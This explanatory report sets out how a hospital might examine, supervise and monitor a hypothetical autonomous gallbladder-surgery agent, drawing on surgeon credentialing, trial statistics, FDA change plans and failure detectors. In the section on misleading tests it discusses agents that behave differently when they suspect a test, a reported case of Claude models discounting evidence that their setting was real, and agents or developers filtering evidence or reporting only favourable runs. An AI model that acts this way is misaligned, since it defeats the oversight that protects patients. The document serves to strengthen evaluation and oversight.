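Hospitals should not rely on reputation alone for AI agents either. A developer may have an excellent record with an earlier agent, or with the same agent at another hospital. Under the Joint Commission's approach, that record could supplement local evidence but never replace it. A certificate from a regulator or a developer should also not be enough on its own.

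Stony Brook's requirement of a minimum score in every category suits agents even better than it suits surgeons, because an agent's skills can be so uneven. A category that doesn't come up during the evaluation can't be scored, so the evaluator should make sure that every category does, which may mean deliberately causing a problem such as bleeding in a bench trial.

Two of the guidelines that Burke and colleagues reviewed recommend that proctoring continue until both the proctor and the surgeon are satisfied. A surgeon who feels unready can therefore prolong the supervision, but feeling ready isn't enough to end it. An AI agent's assessment of its own readiness could be treated the same way.

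The case numbers are much harder to transfer to an agent, because they depend on surgical experience that it doesn't have. Five proctored cases may be enough for a surgeon who has done the operation hundreds of times with other instruments. The hypothetical gallbladder agent has no conventional privilege to build on, so its proctored cases would have to show whether it can operate at all. It would need far more of them, after much more testing outside the body.

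The agent also has no conventional surgical skill to fall back on. A surgeon whose robot fails can finish the operation with ordinary instruments. If the agent's policy fails, someone else has to finish the operation, and that person must be close enough to arrive in time. This counts heavily against the agent's request to work with a surgeon on call but not watching.

Personal recommendations are also much less useful for an AI agent. A colleague who vouches for a surgeon may have seen years of their decisions, including times they cancelled an operation or called for help, but nobody has observed a new version of a policy for that long.

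Licensing and liability also discourage surgeons from taking on cases that are beyond them, even when no written rule forbids it. Surgeons who hurt patients through recklessness can lose their privileges, their licence and their income, and the record follows them to the next hospital. Switching off an agent doesn't punish it in the same way, and there is little reason to expect the threat to make it act more carefully. The developer and the hospital can be held to account, but only if a contract or a court has made clear which of them pays. Hospitals haven't always settled who is liable even when two surgeons share the controls and no agent is involved.

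## Running the examination and the supervised trials

Hospitals give surgeons more independence in stages, and an evaluator can test the hypothetical gallbladder agent the same way. The agent starts on simulated patients, then uses a real robot to operate on pig tissue, then on live animals if necessary, and finally on patients with a surgeon watching. Before each stage, the evaluator writes down how many cases it includes, which results let the agent continue and which stop it. Setting these criteria in advance makes it harder for anyone involved to dismiss a bad result afterward.

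### Four stages

The examination begins with simulator cases that the developer has never seen. Independent examiners build the cases, keep them where neither the developer nor the agent can access them, and test the exact version of the agent that the claim covers. Simulated patients are easy to create, so the examiners can include many cases with slipping clips or poor camera views. They can also add patients outside the claim's limits, for whom the agent should stop and call the surgeon.

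A robot that fails in simulation may still succeed on real tissue. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to remove a rabbit's appendix. Their chosen policy strained an instrument more than 10 mm away from its entry port in 3 of 16 simulated runs, but never did so in about 18 minutes of operation on the real robot with a rabbit cadaver. An agent that fails in simulation could therefore get another chance if paired trials show that the simulator caused the failure.

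Bench trials come next because a policy that looks sound on a computer can be dangerous on a real robot. In *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent wrote policies for a motorised endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera. One policy steered towards an opening and moved forward once it seemed lined up, which agreed with the recorded data. When tested on the real robot in a physical model, it lunged forward after a median of 0.15 seconds. All 16 attempts failed and needed an emergency stop, so the researchers ended the test. No supervisor can react in 0.15 seconds, so the robot also needs limits on speed and force that the agent can't change.

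Sixteen emergency stops in a row may be acceptable on a physical model, but not in an animal. An animal trial is justified only if bench tests leave a question open, such as whether a clip holds while the animal breathes and heals. Yee and colleagues ran their policy on four live rabbits. It completed three appendectomies and was in control for about 66 seconds in total. All four animals survived the week of follow-up. The team had retrained the policy from scratch on recordings from live animals, so the successful bench results came from a different version.

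During supervised use on patients, a surgeon at first approves every clip and cut before the jaws close. If the results are good enough, the surgeon then watches without approving each action, and only after that moves further away. The table gives the conditions for the invented agent.

| Stage | Move on when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden simulator cases | The agent completes the planned number of new cases without a serious error, in every patient group the claim covers | It makes a serious error, unless paired trials show that the simulator caused it |
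| Bench trials | It completes the planned number of operations on different organs, and responds correctly to staged bleeding, slipped clips and a blocked camera | It makes more serious errors than the plan allows, or needs repeated emergency stops |
| Animal trials, if justified | It handles the open question in every animal, including during follow-up | It seriously injures an animal, or moves too fast for the supervisor to react |
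| Supervised use on patients | It completes the planned number of operations at one level of supervision, which earns the next level only | It seriously injures a patient, or a surgeon has to prevent such an injury |

If the developer changes the policy after a failure, the new version starts again with new cases. The developer can still use the old cases to find faults, but only as practice material.

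### Who grades, and on what

The examiners should choose the cases, run the robot and keep the recordings, and their pay should not depend on the result. Ng and colleagues separated some of these roles. Their coding agent could analyse results and rewrite policies, but people authorised each run on the robot and labelled the outcomes. Those people were the system's own developers, so a readiness examination would need outsiders to do this work.

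Examiners need a checklist to decide whether an operation succeeded. Zbinden and colleagues wrote one for each clipping and cutting task. For the first clip, the applier has to surround the left tube and close, and the clip has to stay on when the applier opens again. An attempt that misses any item fails. This checklist would catch a clip that slides off at once, but not one that leaks an hour later.

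Rating scales add a judgement of technique. OSATS covers gentleness, use of time and motion, instrument handling, flow, and tissue exposure, and includes an overall score. The version in *Performance with robotic surgery versus 3D- and 2D-laparoscopy* runs from 1 for "deficient/traumatic" to 5 for "master/flawless". GEARS was designed for robotic surgery and has six categories, which are depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, force control, autonomy, and robot control. Some studies, such as *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, use a shorter form without autonomy. GOALS suits comparisons with surgeons who do keyhole surgery by hand.

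A robot can score well on these scales without operating safely. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that, in a preliminary comparison, the Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon and made less movement overall. But the researchers had altered the instruments so that the robot went through the motions without clipping or cutting anything. A policy with good technique could also clip the wrong duct. The evaluator should therefore use the ratings to find weaknesses, require a minimum score in every category, and count serious errors separately.

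The people scoring the videos shouldn't know who or what was operating. A policy may have a recognisable way of moving, so removing names isn't enough. The examiners can mix its videos with videos of surgeons remotely controlling the same robot with the same instruments. The surgeons' results also show whether the cases were fair. In one set of Ng and colleagues' tests on pig tissue, the best policy succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts. Experienced and novice human operators each succeeded in all 21, so the task was clearly possible with that equipment.

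The examination needs more than one scorer, because a single set of marks can't show how much scorers disagree. *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic Surgery* used seven experts, chosen at random from twelve, to score anonymous videos separately. Each had done more than 500 robotic procedures. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to find a sympathetic scorer.

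Scorers can rank operations in nearly the same order and still disagree about who passes. In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, two raters scored ten practice videos. The correlation between their scores was 0.95 for OSATS and 0.84 for a modified GEARS, but their OSATS scores differed by an average of 2.1 points, which could change a borderline result. The examination's raters therefore need to practise on the same sample videos and compare their actual marks, and a third rater should settle large differences.

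Raters may also score carelessly. *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment* excluded a rater who gave identical marks for every item on four of nine forms. Paid crowds cannot replace expert raters either. In *Evaluating the evaluators*, crowdsourced GEARS scores did not significantly distinguish novices from experts in two general surgery procedures.

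Even the best scorer can't see everything on video. *Preliminary translational assessment of robotic surgery skills for vascular dissection* added checks for accidental contact with a blood vessel and for signs of stretching, but an expert still had to judge these by eye. On the bench, examiners can put a force sensor under the liver, pump coloured fluid through the clipped duct to look for leaks, and examine the tissue for tears. The readings should go straight to the examiners so that the agent can't edit or filter the evidence used to grade it.

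### Automated graders

Careful scoring takes a lot of time. In the prostate suturing study, one rater spent about 100 hours scoring skill and marking errors in 54 videos that totaled less than four and a half hours. At that rate per video, 299 cases would take about 550 hours, or longer if the videos showed whole operations. Evaluators may therefore want to give the scoring to an AI model.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. The models did well when they only had to see whether an object had moved, but none scored above 60% on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. Judging whether a clip has sealed a duct also depends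 on contact.

When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success, and longer reasoning did not remove this bias. Letting the three best models vote barely helped. Cropping the picture to the important area added about two percentage points.

Newer models may do better, and a judge trained for one robot can already be much more accurate. Chen (2026) reports in *RoboJev* that such a judge reached 95% balanced accuracy on new recordings from the same model of robot arm. However, the specialised training did not improve its ability to separate success from failure on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, where its AUROC was 89%, compared with 90% for the model it was built from.

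An automated judge can also be too strict. When GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots for *OSCAR* (2026), it recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. Evaluators need to test each judge on videos of the same robot and operation that human experts have already scored.

Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, and 3 of 300 operations include a serious error. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 46% chance of catching all three errors, and it also flags about 68 good operations. At 95% accuracy, it has an 86% chance of catching all three. That is good enough to choose which videos people should watch first, but not to decide which videos they can skip.

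### Counting takeovers

When a surgeon takes over from the robot, the operation counts as a failure of independent performance even if the patient is fine, because it doesn't show that the robot can work without a surgeon.

Suppose the invented agent performs 100 supervised operations, 20 of them difficult. The surgeon takes over in 12 of the difficult ones, and no patient is hurt. The agent has finished only 88 of the 100 operations by itself, and only 8 of the 20 difficult ones. The developer could still truthfully report "no injuries in 100 operations". It could also leave out the takeovers and claim 88 successes out of 88.

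Ng and colleagues kept every emergency stop in the total as an unsuccessful attempt. Yee and colleagues also counted their fourth rabbit operation as unsuccessful, although the policy did not cause the failure. A safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the operation at the handover, before the policy could act, and people finished it by hand. Three out of four is still the right count, because a patient would be treated by the whole system.

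Even that result depended on human help. The surgeon pressed a key to set the phase of the operation for the policy, because the program meant to recognise the phase matched the surgeon's judgement only 25% of the time. Yee and colleagues say that the robot was not fully autonomous. The robot therefore scores three out of four on a claim that it can do everything except choose the phase, and zero on a claim that it can work alone.

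Some takeovers will be unnecessary, because a nervous surgeon may step in when the robot was about to do the right thing. Counting those as failures is a little unfair to the agent, but the alternative is to guess how the operation would have ended. Blinded examiners can review the recording and decide whether the takeover also prevented a serious error, which the evaluator counts separately. On the bench, examiners can let the robot continue and see what happens, which is a good reason to do as many trials as possible there.

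### How many clean cases are enough

The formula for missing a rare injury, (1 − p)ⁿ, also works backwards, from a number of clean cases n to an upper limit on the failure rate p. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run that clean would have only a 5% chance of happening:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well once n is above about 20. The limit means that any robot with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that this robot is safe.

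| Cases with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Three clean cases therefore don't rule out a robot that fails more often than it succeeds. To support the 1% limit in the invented claim, the evaluator needs 299 clean cases, or 349 to match the agent's stated confidence of 97%. These numbers also depend on the examiners noticing every serious error. If they catch only 80%, then 299 apparently clean cases rule out only error rates above 1.25%.

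Requiring a perfect record will also reject many good robots. A robot with a true serious-error rate of 0.5%, half the allowed limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a serious error. The evaluator can reject fewer of them, with the same assurance, by allowing one error in 473 cases or two in 628. A robot with a rate of 0.1% would pass the 299-case test 74% of the time and the 628-case test 97%.

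The evaluator has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose the robot makes one error in the first 299 cases and the developer then asks to switch to the 473-case plan. If the evaluator always agrees, the chance of passing a robot with a true error rate of 1% rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

### Why repeats count for less

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Ten attempts on one gallbladder are not independent, because the duct has the same width and position every time. A policy that handles that anatomy well will probably succeed in all ten.

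Suppose a policy always fails on one kind of anatomy, found in 2% of patients, and never fails otherwise. The chance of missing this fault is about 0.2% in 300 attempts on 300 different organs, but 55% if the 300 attempts are made on only 30 organs, ten on each.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent cases the repeats are worth:

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number on each organ, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same organ. With 300 attempts, ten per organ and a correlation of 0.5, there are only about 55 effective cases, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. If the robot never fails, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the results, so the safest choice is to count each organ once, which gives an upper limit of 9.5% for thirty organs.

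Ng and colleagues treated their six pig tissue specimens as the independent units and the seven attempts on each as repetitions. Different organs can also be too alike. For example, Hansen and colleagues bought all the gallbladders for the Johns Hopkins training data from one supplier. The examiners should vary the source of the tissue, the lighting, the robot and the people setting it up wherever the claim covers those differences.

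### Eight successes out of eight

The best-known result close to the invented claim comes from Kim and colleagues, who reported in *Science Robotics* in July 2025 that the Johns Hopkins robot SRT-H succeeded on all eight of its test gallbladders.

After eight cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 31%. This limit applies to organs like those eight, outside the body. Because the training data left out abnormal anatomy, an evaluator would also want to know how the researchers chose the eight test organs.

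Counting each operation's 17 tasks separately does not create more evidence about whole operations. The result becomes 136 successes out of 136, which sounds far stronger and gives an upper limit on the failure rate of only 2.2% per task. But a patient needs all 17 tasks to go well, and with a 2.2% chance of failure at each, about 31% of operations would include at least one failure, the same figure as before.

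The robot made some mistakes, as its designers expected. Every three seconds, its planner checks recent images and decides whether to continue or send a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". To teach the robot to recover, people deliberately put it in bad positions and recorded how to get out of them, according to Kim and colleagues' project page.

The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, or nearly 50 times in all, ZME Science reports. No person stepped in, so these corrections do not count as takeovers. They are good evidence that the robot can recover from small mistakes, which a real operation will require. But the planner picked the right type of correction only 70% of the time, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. A wrong correction may do no harm while the jaws are open, since another can follow three seconds later, but it could be serious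 just before a clip closes.

People also loaded new clips and changed the instruments while the robot paused. A nurse does this in an ordinary operation, so it is reasonable not to count it as a takeover. The claim should still mention this help, because the robot can't finish without it.

None of this is a criticism of the experiment, because Kim and colleagues claimed "step-level autonomy" and a milestone towards clinical use, not permission to operate on people. Eight organs are enough to show that the method can work, but an evaluator who wants to support a 1% limit needs 291 more.

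### How a test can mislead

A policy may do well because its training data overlaps with the test. If a developer trains it on most of the recordings from one gallbladder and tests it on the rest, the test uses new recordings of anatomy already covered in training. The examiners should use different organs for training and testing, as Kim and colleagues did.

Developing a policy in one setting can also inflate its score there. Ng and colleagues' coding agent used failures on the physical model to improve its policy over four generations, and successes rose from 2 to 17 out of 21. When the researchers then froze the policy and changed the lighting, the physical model or the endoscope, it succeeded in only 13 to 15. This was still much better than the first version, but 17 out of 21 would have overstated how well the policy worked under the new conditions.

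Scores from recordings can be even more misleading. Ng and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the camera and repeated the previous human movement. It matched the recordings better than their real policies did, because people rarely change direction suddenly. It would have been useless on a patient, since it needed a human movement to copy at every step.

Choosing the best of many versions also inflates the result. Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of their system in simulation, with 16 runs each, and the winner succeeded in 81%. If all 31 versions had a true success rate of 50%, the best would still score about 75% on average through luck. The real versions did differ, some of them greatly, and the team then tested the winner on a real robot. A new test is the right remedy because the luck that helped a version win does not carry over.

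A developer could also repeat the whole test and report only the best set of trials. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 17% chance of eight successes in a row, but if the developer runs 20 sets of eight, the chance that at least one is perfect is 97%. The examiners can prevent this selective reporting by registering every trial before it starts and publishing all the results.

The agent may behave differently if it concludes that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, during cybersecurity tests that accidentally had internet access, Claude models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real. A surgical agent with this fault might take risks with a real patient that it considers acceptable in a simulation. Another agent might be unusually careful during an examination and less careful afterwards. The concern applies mainly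 to the language model that plans the operation, although a policy that only turns images into movements can also react to a rack or clamp seen in training.

The examiners can reduce these differences by using the same instructions, equipment and timing as in ordinary use. They can also compare results from matching cases with and without signs of a test. This will reveal a large change in behaviour but probably not a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 3%, they would need about 770 cases of each kind. Telling the agent that every case is real is a poor solution, because the agent may not believe it and could take the instruction as a sign of a test.

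### Why ask an agent for 299 cases when surgeons do five?

No hospital requires a surgeon to complete 299 clean cases before granting privileges, and some require only one proctored case on a new robot. If five cases are enough for a person, requiring 299 from an agent can look like prejudice against machines.

But the surgeon had already done hundreds of conventional operations before the five cases, and colleagues would have noticed if one patient in 20 had come back with a serious injury. The surgeon also belongs to a large group with similar training, whose injury rates are known from many thousands of operations. There is no comparable group for a new policy, so almost all the evidence has to come from its own trials.

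Mistakenly approving an AI agent can also harm many more people than mistakenly approving a surgeon. A surgeon with a serious error rate of 2% who does 100 operations a year harms about two patients a year. A developer can copy a policy to hundreds of hospitals. If the copies do 50,000 operations a year, the same error rate harms about 1,000 patients, who may all have the same unusual anatomy.

It is fair to object that 299 cases without an error is a harsh test, since a surgeon with an error rate of 0.5% would usually fail it too. But that is an argument for a longer series that allows a few errors, not for a series of five. To reduce the risk to patients, the agent can first do hundreds of operations on the bench, which can't establish its error rate in people but can screen out a bad policy before it is used on a patient. During the operations on patients, a surgeon watches every step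 and can intervene. A hospital that does ten suitable operations a week would finish 299 in about seven months.

The right number also depends on what happens to patients without the robot. If they would otherwise get no operation, a limit of 5% might be reasonable, and 59 clean cases would support it. That reasoning doesn't apply to the invented agent, because it would replace the close attention of a surgeon who is already in the building.

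## Keeping the permission valid after release

Passing the examination is evidence about one version of the agent, on one kind of robot, with the patients and instruments the examiners chose. If the hypothetical gallbladder agent earns permission to operate, that evidence starts to go out of date as soon as any of these changes.

Unlike a surgeon's skill, which usually fades slowly without practice, a policy stays the same when it sits unused. But it can become a different policy overnight if the developer installs new weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the robot moves. A hospital can also alter the agent's performance without changing the policy, by fitting a new camera or buying another supplier's clips. Other changes are unplanned, such as wear in a joint or a gradual rise in the share of patients with inflamed gallbladders.

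### When a surgeon's permission lapses

Hospitals count recent cases as a rough check that a surgeon is still in practice. Deaconess Hospital's *Credentialing Criteria for Robotic Assisted Surgery Privileges*, in the version its board approved in February 2023, requires at least 20 robotic cases in two years for renewal. A surgeon with three to 19 cases must do one more under a proctor, who must confirm in writing that it was satisfactory. A surgeon with fewer than three must start again as a beginner, with simulator exercises, four hours of hands-on training, two cases as an assistant and three proctored operations.

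Credentialing Resource Center's *Tip* (2020) offers hospitals sample wording for gynaecologists whose robotic privileges have lapsed. Within three months, they must do at least one robotic procedure, or as many as the hospital's proctoring process requires. Otherwise, they must apply from the beginning. One successful procedure is very little evidence by itself, since it rules out only failure rates above 95%. Such a rule makes sense only because the surgeon was competent before the gap and has probably not forgotten everything.

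Counting cases is a poor way to decide whether a policy is still safe, but it is a suitable way to check whether the people who may have to take over from it are still in practice. A surgeon who spends two years watching the agent clip ducts may be out of practice when it fails. Deaconess Hospital counts only cases in which the surgeon was the main operator, so watching the agent would not count toward keeping surgical privileges.

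Deaconess Hospital also refuses to renew a surgeon's privileges based on a colleague's letter if the surgeon hasn't done enough cases. Similarly, a developer's assurance that an update is minor should not be enough to keep an agent's permission valid. However, the hospital's robotic privileges cover every brand of keyhole surgery robot, which would be far too broad for an agent.

### Which changes need a new examination

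The three levels in Deaconess Hospital's rules can still serve as a model, with the type of change replacing the number of recent cases.

| Re-examination | Changes that require it | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Full | New policy weights, a new language model that plans or corrects the steps, a different robot or type of instrument, a new operation or patient group, or less supervision | Repeats every stage with new cases |
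| Partial | A replacement camera, clips of the same design from a new supplier, a repaired joint, or a new language model that only writes reports | Tests everything the change could affect and a random sample of the rest, then returns to close supervision for a set number of operations |
| None | Changes that cannot reach the robot's sensing, decisions or movements, such as a new layout for the billing screen | Confirms that the checksums of the control software still match |

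The middle row is the hardest to get right. A partial examination with 59 clean cases rules out only failure rates above 5%, so supporting the 1% limit also requires an argument that most of the earlier evidence still applies. Such an argument can be wrong. In the retractor experiment, a change in how the system processed camera images made most real grasps fail but hardly affected the simulated ones. A camera change therefore needs bench trials, and any unexpected failure in them should lead to a full examination.

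The evaluator should classify each change, because the developer saves time and money by calling it small. Small changes also add up, and after ten partial examinations the agent may have little in common with the version that passed the full examination. The evaluator should therefore compare each update with that version, not just the previous one.

Developers can fairly object that this would slow down improvements, including safety fixes. If a full examination takes months, patients might be stuck with a version with a known fault. But while the fix is being examined, the hospital can stop using the agent or restrict it, for example by having a surgeon approve every clip.

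### Planned changes and the FDA

In the US, the maker of an AI medical device can ask the FDA to authorise some future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and the effects the changes are expected to have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application each time, provided it follows the plan.

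Under FDA's 2024 version of the same guidance, a plan may cover changes such as retraining the model on new data from the same kinds of patients and sensors, accepting images from another make of camera, or adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. For the invented agent, a plan could include retraining on more recordings of the same operation.

Each change in the plan has to be specific, with a pass mark set beforehand, so "improve clipping" would be too vague. The test data have to be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA considers most changes to a device's approved uses too difficult to assess in advance. A plan therefore couldn't turn a clipping agent into one that removes appendixes, and it probably couldn't let the agent operate without a supervising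 surgeon either.

The FDA will consider plans in which software updates itself, and suggests that makers set limits on such updates. Even good limits might not be enough for a surgical policy that kept learning between operations, because the second patient would already be operated on by a version that nobody had examined.

If a maker doesn't follow its plan, for example by releasing an update that missed its pass mark, the device generally becomes illegal to sell. The law also guards against gradual drift. When a maker seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one, it must use the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, without any later changes made under a plan.

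*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one of these plans. In 74% of those plans, the maker reported how it would notify users of changes. Makers can also introduce changes they judge too minor to need an application, whether or not they have a plan. A hospital's contract should therefore require notice of every update, and the hospital should check the software's checksum before each operation. The FDA's authorisation allows a maker to sell the updated device, but the hospital still has to decide whether to let it operate.

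Language models make updates harder to track. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026, summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that generative AI medical devices can change through new models or prompts. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, makers may have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that existing quality rules call for new checks when the design changes, but these devices may drift without any distinct change. The discussion paper suggests repeating benchmark tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the device's work.

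Lenz also reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could work for software whose mistakes a doctor can correct, but it is a bad approach for cutting ducts, because monitoring would detect the injury only after it had happened. The FDA has not adopted the idea, and its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as for discussion only. More specific rules may follow, since Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on both is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

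### Spotting a rising failure rate

Some changes come without an update or a notice, so the hospital also has to watch the results. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total that rises after each failure and falls slightly after each success. The hospital stops the work when the total reaches an alarm level.

A failure here could be any operation with a takeover or a serious error. A serious injury should stop the work immediately, whatever the total is. The hospital chooses an acceptable failure rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. After case t, the new total is:

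Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

where wₜ = ln(p₁ / p₀) after a failure and ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) after a success.

Each result's weight is the natural log of the ratio between its probability under the unacceptable failure rate and its probability under the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate is 2% and the unacceptable rate is 6%, a failure is three times as likely under the unacceptable rate, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10. A success is slightly less likely under the unacceptable rate, so it subtracts about 0.04.

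Suppose the alarm level is 3 and the total starts at zero. If the agent fails in the first, fifth and tenth cases, the total reaches 3 × 1.10 − 7 × 0.04, or just over 3, and the work stops. If the third failure comes in the eleventh case instead, the total reaches just below 3 and there is no alarm yet.

Keeping the total at or above zero prevents a good record from hiding a new problem. Without that rule, 500 successes would lower the total to about −21, and the agent would then have to fail 22 times in a row to set off the alarm.

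A lower alarm level catches problems sooner but also stops more agents that are working properly. The averages in the table are approximate and assume the total starts at zero.

| Alarm level | Failures that trigger it from zero | Cases until a false alarm, if the true rate is 2% | Cases until an alarm, if the true rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 within 6 cases | 380 | 55 |
| 3 | 3 within 10 cases | 1,300 | 90 |
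| 4 | 4 within 13 cases | 4,000 | 130 |

At ten operations a week, an alarm level of 3 would stop a good agent about once every two and a half years. The alarm would take about nine weeks to detect a rise in the failure rate to 6%, and five or six operations would have failed by then. Detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 3% would take about twice as long.

Copies of an agent can share a chart in a way that surgeons can't. If 100 hospitals use the same version and each does ten operations a week, a chart of their combined results would show a rise to 6% in about a day. At level 3, it would also give a false alarm about every nine days, so the shared chart needs a higher level. Each hospital should still keep its own chart, since a shared one could hide a badly aligned camera at a single site.

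An alarm doesn't show whether the policy has changed or the hospital has started giving the agent harder cases. Statisticians can allow for harder cases by setting separate acceptable and unacceptable rates for each group of patients before the results come in.

### Deciding when to hand over

A chart can stop the next operation, but the patient already on the table needs someone to notice the problem within seconds. One option is to have the agent hand over control whenever its confidence drops below a threshold. If q is the agent's chance of completing a step safely, and a handover would prevent the error, it should hand over when:

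(1 − q) × cost of an error > cost of a handover

If cutting the wrong duct is 200 times as bad as interrupting the surgeon, the agent should hand over control whenever its confidence, q, is below 99.5%. This rule requires very accurate confidence estimates. Even after correction, the household models' forecasts were far too inaccurate to distinguish 99.5% from 98%.

Yang and colleagues also found that 87.5% of those models' successive reports kept the same forecast of the final result, and about nine in ten of these unchanged forecasts were of complete success. Within a single task, the models' confidence about whether their last action had worked had an average AUROC of 50% to 82%, so for some it was hardly better than chance. But confidence generally fell after an explicit error message, so engineers can have a force sensor or clip sensor send the agent a plain warning.

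A separate failure detector doesn't depend on what the agent reports. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two detectors. One checks whether the policy's planned movements have become erratic, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. Using both can catch more kinds of failure, but it can also cause more false alarms. If each detector raises a false alarm in 5% of good operations, together they could interrupt up to 10%. Both might miss a robot that clips the wrong duct if it moves steadily and seems to be making progress.

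*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested detectors that read a policy's internal state. In a stove task on a real robot, the best detector caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. In a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures, including all six on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those four attempts stopped before reaching any state the detector had learned to recognise.

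These tests are too small to give precise rates. For the stove task, the 95% intervals run from about 39% to 94% for failures caught and from under 1% to 53% for false alarms. If the observed rates held in surgery and 2% of operations were going to fail, then in 1,000 operations the detector would catch about 15 of the 20 failures and also interrupt about 120 good operations. Only about one alarm in nine would be real, and surgeons might start to ignore the alarms.

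The warnings also have to come early enough. When the detector caught a failure in the stove task, the median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. In another of the paper's tests, a detector caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, but the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun. That may be soon enough to save a dropped cup, but it is too late if the robot has already cut a duct.

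*RESCUE* (2026) tests whether acting on an alarm still helps. It returns the robot and its policy to a saved state, tries different interventions from there and compares what finishing the task would then take. Examiners can do this in simulation, but they can't restore tissue that has been cut. On the bench, they can instead trigger alarms at unexpected moments and count how often the surgeon takes over before any damage occurs.

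A surgeon watching with a hand on the stop control might halt the robot within two seconds, but would probably need longer to work out what was wrong and continue safely. A surgeon elsewhere in the building could not react in time. The robot therefore has to stop itself when an alarm sounds, and engineers have to define a safe stop for each step, since freezing while holding a bleeding vessel is different from freezing while letting go of one.

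The best time to stop is before an irreversible step. The robot can pause with the clip applier or scissors around the duct but still open, while the detector runs and a surgeon looks at the image. A false alarm then delays the operation by a few seconds, and the surgeon doesn't have to react faster than the jaws can close. But this requires a surgeon to watch every clip and cut, and the invented agent asked to work without that supervision.

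## A proposed standard, applied to one claim

A decision on the gallbladder agent is easier to defend if it follows rules that apply to every agent. The nine clauses below are a proposal for such rules. No regulator, hospital or standards body has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether they would prevent injuries.

1. Before testing starts, the developers put the claim in writing, in a form that a test could prove wrong. Otherwise they can decide after a failure what the claim meant.
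2. The agent's confidence earns no credit towards approval, although the evaluator may use its doubts to choose tests or to stop them. Agents have often been confident about tasks they went on to fail.
3. A simulator result counts only after the evaluator has corrected it with paired trials on a real robot. The simulated score alone can't show how large the simulator's error is.
4. Examiners whom the developer did not choose, and whose pay doesn't depend on the result, pick the cases, score them and keep the recordings. Anyone who gains from a pass is more likely to excuse a failure.
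5. The harm that an error could do determines the number of trials. A short record without injuries can't rule out a rare one.
6. Permission covers one task, one version of the system and one level of supervision. A change to any of these can introduce errors that the tests had no chance to catch.
7. The agent gains independence in stages, and the evaluator writes down before each stage which results will stop it. People who want a project to succeed find it easy to explain away a bad result afterwards.
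8. Any change that could affect the robot's sensing, decisions or movements requires a new examination, as large as the change warrants. The old results describe a system that the hospital no longer uses.
9. Developers and hospitals publish every failure, including takeovers. Otherwise another hospital may discover the same fault on a patient.

### The decision on the gallbladder agent

The agent's 97% confidence is weak evidence that it is ready. In the Bayesian example, a claim of readiness raised the probability that a robot was ready from 30% to 34%. Clause 2 excludes even this small increase, because rewarding confidence would encourage developers to train agents to sound confident.

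The developers' 40,000 simulated runs include practice, so suppose the examiners run 700 new cases. The agent succeeds in 90% of them, and the correction from 60 paired trials on pig tissue lowers this to about 77%. All 70 simulated failures happen when a clip slips and the robot can't recover it. The simulator records no serious errors, which, taken at face value, would support an upper limit of about 0.4% on the serious error rate, below the 1% that the agent claimed.

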